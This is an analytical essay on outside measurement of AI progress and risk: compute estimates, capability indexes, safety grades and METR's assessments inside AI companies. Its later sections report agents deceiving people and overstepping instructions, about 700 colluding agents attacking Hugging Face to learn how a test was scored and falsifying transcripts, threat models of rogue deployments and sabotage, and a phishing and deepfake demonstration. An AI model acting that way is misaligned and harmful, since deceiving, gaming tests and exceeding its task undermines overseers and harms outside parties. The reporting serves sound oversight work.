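Outsiders can rarely check these estimates against the true figures. Anthropic made a partial check possible on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

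Outsiders had not merely counted a stage of training that Anthropic left out. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that McCandlish had confirmed that the ceiling includes reinforcement learning.

An overestimate of threefold or even tenfold would still fall within the range Epoch AI allows for its less certain entries, so the correction doesn't show that those ranges were wrong. But it does suggest that outsiders' estimates were biased upward. Errors that nearly all go in the same direction don't cancel in an average over many models, as a mix of overestimates and underestimates largely would. Any ranking of companies by compute, or any trend line that relies on one company's models, will therefore be off by a similar amount.

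A likely cause of the overestimates is that the method based on test scores doesn't account for efficient training, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The company's spending may also have led people to assume that each new Claude came from a very large training run. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You put its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But Anthropic also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the high spending figure and a lower figure for training compute can both be right.

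The disclosure gives a ceiling for most of the year's models but no figure for any particular one, and people outside Anthropic can't verify it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that under its wording the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Between the two corrections, researchers mostly had to guess. McCandlish accepted that publishing the information would help Anthropic's competitors, which is the usual reason for keeping it secret.

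### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Compute is a measure of what goes into a model. For what comes out, Epoch AI merges scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It relies on a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks at once by finding the values that best reproduce those scores. No model needs to take every test, as long as there is enough overlap in the tests that different models take. If GPT-4 took an old benchmark and a newer one, its results link the models that took only the first with those that took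 only the second.

If α is 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty would score 27% on it, a model level with it 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. In general, each extra unit of capability multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by a fixed amount, which differs between benchmarks.

The scale is a convention, much like the IQ scale. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that the same model scored 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 50% more capable than one that scores 100, and scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

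In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a year earlier, a score of 154, with an interval about seven points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4. If the newer models' scores are about as uncertain, a five-point lead is weak evidence of which model is better, but a 20-point rise in a year is much larger than the uncertainty.

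The same analysis found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Epoch AI linked the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and to companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

### Does the index have a real scale?

Gregory Lewis's August 2026 objection that benchmarks rank models without measuring the gaps between them also applies to that claim. The claim holds only if a point of ECI stands for the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis objects to the logistic curve, not to the arbitrary zero, which Celsius also has. Other S-shaped curves fit benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently, so the distances between models depend partly on Epoch AI's choice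 of formula.

He says this does limited harm. When he replaced the models' scores with their ranks, the two had a correlation of about 0.97, so charts of them look much the same. Rank is still a poor measure of progress, because a company that split one large upgrade into a hundred small releases would appear to have sped up progress enormously.

His more serious complaint is that people design benchmarks around the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower band of ability than the last, small real gains would produce big jumps in scores, and the index could keep rising in a straight line. The statistical method can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has exactly the same shape once it has been shifted and stretched, which is only roughly true of real benchmarks. Without that assumption, the data show the order of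 the models but not the size of the gaps between them.

Even a perfect scale would measure how well models do on benchmarks, which isn't the same as what they can do. Lewis compares the problem to football. Zinedine Zidane was better than the average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but there is no natural unit for measuring the two gaps. He also points out that ECI rises in a fairly straight line while METR's time horizons shoot upwards, though both cover much the same models over the same years. Taken literally, METR's hours would make the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 bigger than all the progress before it.

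This criticism doesn't change the order of the models, which is most of what matters to someone who wants to know whether an open model has caught up with last year's best. It is a bigger problem for claims about the speed of progress. In defence of the 2024 acceleration, Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons, which also sped up that year, though by 40% and in October. Lewis replies that both measures might share the same flaw. Epoch AI also has some evidence against the acceleration, since one of the four measures it checked, based on a set of unusual coding problems called WeirdML, showed none. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, a setting that companies haven't concentrated on in training.

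The speed-up may also have been less general than a single line suggests. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page the pseudonymous writer has kept adding to since 2024, the acceleration was in OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models show no change in 2024 and a similar doubling of pace in late 2025.

Some acceleration in 2024 still seems more likely than none. For the index to show an acceleration that didn't happen, the relation between its scores and real ability would have had to change quite sharply just when companies changed how they trained their models. But "almost twice as fast" describes the growth in index scores, and nobody knows how much faster the models' real abilities grew.

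### What OpenAI's pretraining data show

A measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks would help, and OpenAI published one in November 2026. Companies first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and only later train it to solve problems and follow instructions. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Researchers often convert this into perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of ten means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

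OpenAI released the figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that releasing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

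METR analysed the numbers within days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the bend and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

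The most obvious objection is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that by most accounts the company had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. In March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the line is steep because OpenAI fixed an old problem and then used computing power it already had. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation and calls the main plot clickbait. That word is harsh for a measurement nobody seems to dispute, but the criticism is fair about what readers will take from the plot. Nine months of one company's models isn't enough to tell whether this was a catch-up, which would end once OpenAI had caught up, or an acceleration that came from AI doing the research, which might continue.

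Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development, as Pachocki had proposed. Pachocki himself had named four difficulties, including that the figures are hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project list all four in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and add that companies could game the measure.

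Oddly, the loss data bend sharply in 2026 while ECI doesn't. In a note of 5 December, METR hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Lewis's essay offers a simpler explanation, that loss is no more a true scale of capability than the other measures are. He likens it to reaction time, which correlates with intelligence in people but doesn't change in proportion to it. If he is right, loss falling seven times as fast needn't mean that anything else is changing seven times as fast.

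### Grading the companies

None of these numbers measures how careful a company is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to judge that from outside, and it gives companies letter grades, as American schools do. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies, and the fourth, in July 2026, covers nine.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect the evidence, including research papers, policy documents, news reports, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey. For the July edition, they stopped collecting on 3 June. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then grade each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that they can weight as they see fit. The final grade is an average. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or were split.

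| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade in December 2025 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
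| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | D- | F |

"Existential safety" refers to a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, and no company did well on it. Some changes in the overall grades are tiny. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The gaps between the groups of companies are much larger, so a slightly different panel would probably have ranked the same three companies at the top.

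A different kind of panel might have graded less strictly. This one includes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. But it also includes David Krueger, who initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute that chose them also campaigns, and it says openly that it wants the grades to put pressure on companies' reputations. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely would have little reason to grade "existential safety" as a separate area.

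Companies can give their side in the survey before the panel grades them. Their public answers usually address specific criticisms. In July the reviewers faulted Anthropic, which ranked first, for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that the strike killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the system had been used, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision.

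The case illustrates a common objection to the index, that grading documents rewards paperwork. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves in use. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, and another eight concern safety frameworks and governance, which outsiders know mostly from what companies publish. The three leading companies all got their best grade for information sharing. A company could also publish a safety framework and publicise a whistleblower policy without making its models any safer, yet the institute lists both among the steps that would raise a company's score "with relatively modest effort".

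The reviewers did look beyond company documents to some extent, grading companies on benchmark results and on harms already occurring. They also criticised safety frameworks that lacked measurable limits or independent audits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with their finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Outsiders could notice this only because the companies had put the commitments in writing, which is probably the best argument for rewarding companies that publish such documents.

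Testing the models directly avoids the problem. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a project that tests how models behave as autonomous agents. In its tests, the models differed widely, and open models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worst. But such tests can't show who inside a company has the power to stop a release, a question the index at least includes.

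### Counting harms

Outsiders can also judge AI by recording what has gone wrong. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. It opened to the public in 2020 and belongs to a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a link to a report, usually a news article. Editors check it and decide whether it describes a new incident or one they already have, so twenty articles about the same self-driving car crash count as one incident.

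That rule stops a famous case from inflating the total, but an event that no journalist wrote about usually isn't counted. A deepfake of a politician will be in the newspapers within hours, but if a faulty program turns down someone's application for a flat, the applicant may never learn that AI was involved. So the number of recorded incidents depends not only on how much harm AI does, but also on how interested reporters are in AI, which languages the editors and contributors read, and how much time they have. If the total doubles in a year, harm may have doubled, or newspapers may have hired more technology reporters. Even a complete count would need to be compared with how much people use AI, which has also grown enormously.

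The database is better as a collection of examples. A regulator who wants to know whether a certain kind of failure has ever happened can search it and read the original reports, and one well-documented case is enough to answer the question. The database is much less useful for failures inside AI companies, where an agent may misbehave on a private server and only the staff will know.

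## Getting evidence from inside AI companies and publishing it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally and didn't intend to release. Outsiders couldn't have tested this model beforehand, and they probably couldn't have read about it either, because companies usually publish a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) only when they release a model.

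Even when a model is released, outside tests of the public version come late. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models just before release is not enough, because they can be dangerous before public deployment. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A model prone to sabotage could tamper with that code before any customer had used the model.

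Companies describe some of these risks in public documents, but they decide what to include. Outside testing before release only partly makes up for this. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

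METR has also read companies' private documents. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its draft both with and without the redactions that removed non-public information. For a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In both reviews, METR judged an argument that Anthropic had written about its own models. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) said it planned to regularly assess the risk of loss of control at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

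### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each company gave METR access to the most capable model or models it was using internally, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones, and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

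The companies decided which of their non-public information could be included, but the agreements gave them no right to approve the report itself. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. This time the companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. A company could drop out for any reason before it had approved any non-public information for inclusion, and METR would then not reveal that it had taken part.

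METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* for March to June summarizes the results. On means, agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it about their own use of agents.

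On motive, METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. Given the companies' safeguards, METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

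The upper limit is probably the most valuable part, and METR could hardly have set it from outside. Tests of public models can show that those models are too weak to do something, but the company may already be using a stronger one internally. METR noted that its access let it state a limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. However, the limit applied to the agents of February and March, and it reached readers about two months later.

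METR was unusually frank about the limits on what it published. The companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies had affected the design of the project and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A reader of the Substack version commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

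Letting companies withdraw without public notice seems the most serious of these concessions. When a company redacts a fact, METR still knows the fact and can check its conclusion against it. When a company withdraws, the public doesn't learn that anything is missing, and the company with the worst facts has the most reason to withdraw. Readers therefore can't tell from the four names on the report whether a fifth company started and withdrew. METR also chose not to compare the companies, which limits what a legislator can do with the findings. The Future of Life Institute's grades do compare companies, but they are based mostly on public documents, which are weaker evidence than METR had.

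### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

METR was more critical of one company's reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research and development (R&D) in any field. In a review published on 8 May, METR found that this part of the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

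Much of the criticism was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-judged answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research.

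METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6 since the model's release, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. A summary saying only that an outside body agreed with Anthropic would have left out almost everything useful in the review.

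Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR published two versions of its review. The original covered the report as METR first received it, and the updated version anticipated the revision. METR recommended the original to readers. The revision evidently didn't solve the main problem, since the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

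In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had also read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

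The public wording, "not yet", wasn't false, but it implied some distance from the mark when the private estimate had almost reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also concluded that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by that date. Nobody could have reached the second conclusion with much confidence from the public report.

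Another review shows how much the terms varied, even within one company in one autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review based only on the internal version of the August report. The section covers models that act against their developers' intentions when the stakes are high. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusion.

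### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

After the July incident, OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on. On 28 July METR published an outline of the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might require. The next evening, METR researchers Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk started work at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed on 26 August.

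They had expected to be there for two days. In their first private report, they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August. In their second, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set during a third visit. In the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, plus about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI could have refused them the extra time and data, and the published findings are much better because it agreed.

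The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was previously thought to have involved only one or two. They were among about 1,200 agents that had been communicating with one another when they should have been working separately. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and many had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how a program would score the test, not to steal the answers. They went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

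The evidence had limitations. There were so many long transcripts that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable". Agents in the incident had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, and a small share of the relevant activity was missing from the data.

OpenAI limited the scope to seven questions about a period of less than three weeks. This excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of its investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI released its own report on the same day, so *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the two together. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report and didn't check its claims. METR could therefore tell the public what the agents did and part of why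 they did it, but not whether OpenAI had responded adequately. A month later, METR's president discussed the incident before a Senate subcommittee, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's account except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased some passages in curly brackets. This redaction is fairly harmless because readers still get the substance and can see which words are METR's. METR was satisfied that the public report noted any important omissions.

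METR again described feeling pressure, because a harsh report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after the next serious incident. It acknowledged that this had affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR stood by its conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI, but readers can't tell what a less cautious draft would have contained.

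### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's deepest access so far has been at Anthropic, for a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company was giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public.

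METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

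METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and divided the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 by the rate in the earlier period. The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

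When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration would be an artefact. Lewis's objection to the index's scale also applies to this estimate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August, which compared research with and without AI, whereas METR compared the present with the past. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would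 be about 1.2 times the old one. Progress with AI would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast as without it. This rough calculation ignores the help that AI was already giving before October 2025.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

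The loss matters more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another group might have reached a different view from the same material. Brinsa attributes the estimate of a doubling to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so even the people who had seen the evidence may not all have agreed.

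METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. This may be its most important finding for anyone deciding how urgently to act, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, so not all of it would necessarily strengthen the conclusion.

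Access provided evidence that public data couldn't. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could still interpret the trend as steady except for a single jump at Claude Mythos, and that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. The estimate itself rose only modestly, from an earlier figure of about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller models to about 1.9, a difference well within METR's uncertainty.

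The four projects below differed in how much METR saw and in how much of it the public saw.

| Project | What METR worked from | What the companies could do | What the public didn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public facts from four companies | Redact or anonymise non-public facts; leave silently | Some supporting details, not always noted |
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days at OpenAI; about 1,300 transcripts | Set the scope; redact non-public information | Most direct quotations of agents' reasoning; some figures |
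| October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report alone | Veto the review; redact any part | Nothing |
| November assessment of Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose this | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public learned. Anthropic could have blocked the October review but didn't change it. METR had better terms in November but had to leave out far more, probably because it had seen more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

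### Should outside bodies publish evidence or verdicts?

Cotra, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, made the case for publishing evidence in a personal essay that September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). Many people wanted outside bodies to verify companies' promises to slow down or to audit their safety policies. Cotra thought these roles valuable but premature. Companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

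She therefore wants outside bodies to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence on each, and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could examine the evidence and form their own view on hard questions instead of relying on METR's judgment.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is hard to do in private because sharing information with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards, and their incentives are different because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from going faster. And everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. She offers the Hugging Face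 report as a fairly good example. She thinks a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can, although METR published neither its code nor the instructions it gave to the AI systems that did much of the analysis.

The point about judging evaluators is the most persuasive, and METR's review of the February risk report supports it. Because METR listed its objections to the survey, a statistician outside Anthropic can judge whether they are fair. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, readers have to rely on the evaluator's reputation.

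In its Frontier Risk Report, METR called for the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of AI, with clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. In October 2026 it published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that companies lose control of the frontier models they are developing. That month it also set out a transparency rule for its own assessments. A company may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that the company has done so and whether any finding depends significantly on what is missing.

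The rule improves on the pilot, in which METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant. Under the rule, readers of the November assessment learned at once how much they weren't seeing. But they still couldn't see the missing evidence, and six weeks after Cotra's essay METR was publishing conclusions that outsiders mostly couldn't check.

#### Helping competitors

Cotra's first benefit is that companies can learn from one another through published evidence, but Anthropic made its redactions to keep other developers from learning from what it removed. These aims conflict less when the evidence is about safety. A description of how a company checks its agents' work could help a competitor be more careful without helping it build a stronger model. But much of the evidence about how fast research is going, and why, also shows how to do it faster. METR's material at Anthropic included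 figures on the stages of training and the compute used for each, which would be valuable to a competitor.

People who worry about loss of control have their own reason to want such details kept secret, since a closer race would leave every company less time for safety. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference. METR saw the material and could tell them, but the note at the start of its November assessment quotes Anthropic's explanation without endorsing or disputing it. A sentence on whether METR found the explanation fair would have helped readers judge it without revealing any secrets.

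#### Keeping secrets safe

An outside body that holds several companies' secrets also becomes a target. METR disclosed on 31 August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. But a serious leak would give every company a good excuse to stop cooperating, and the deeper METR's access, the more damage a leak could do.

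#### Dependence on consent

All of this work depends on companies agreeing to it. In September, Anthropic publicly committed to stronger outside assessment. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR needs companies to give it access, and its own notes show that it adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

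Having more evaluators might help, because if two groups separately reached the same conclusion from the same confidential evidence, outsiders would have more reason to believe it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. However, a company with several evaluators can give the best access to the most agreeable one, which is the danger Cotra had in mind.

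Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment couldn't have happened without them. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Legislators could then see the evidence without the company's consent, but unless they published it, scientists outside the company could check METR's reasoning no better than they can now.

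## Live demonstrations and written scenarios

CivAI and the AI Futures Project try to reach legislators and voters, few of whom will ever work through one of METR's reports. CivAI shows them what AI could do to them personally, and the AI Futures Project writes detailed stories, with dates and numbers, about where AI may be heading.

### A cyberattack on a reporter

In February 2024 CivAI's founders ran their cybersecurity demonstration on Ian Krietzberg, a technology reporter, who described it in Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* (2024). Lucas Hansen pasted in the address of Krietzberg's LinkedIn profile and chose a subpoena about a colleague as the topic. Thirty seconds later the software had written a 300-word email in fluent legal language about an invented case. The email implicated a real co-worker the software had found in Krietzberg's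 LinkedIn network. Under the signature was a link that appeared to lead to the sender's LinkedIn profile. A careful recipient who clicked on it to check that the sender existed would land on a copy of LinkedIn that steals passwords.

The software then made pictures of Krietzberg from his five-year-old profile photo. The first showed him at a piano, but a few clicks later he was behind bars in an orange jumpsuit, then holding a gun. Hansen copied in a YouTube interview from 2022, and after a minute or so the group heard a passable clone of Krietzberg's voice saying things he had never said. Finally, a four-word prompt produced a fake New York Times article about his victory in a triathlon, to which the software added unrequested rumours of doping.

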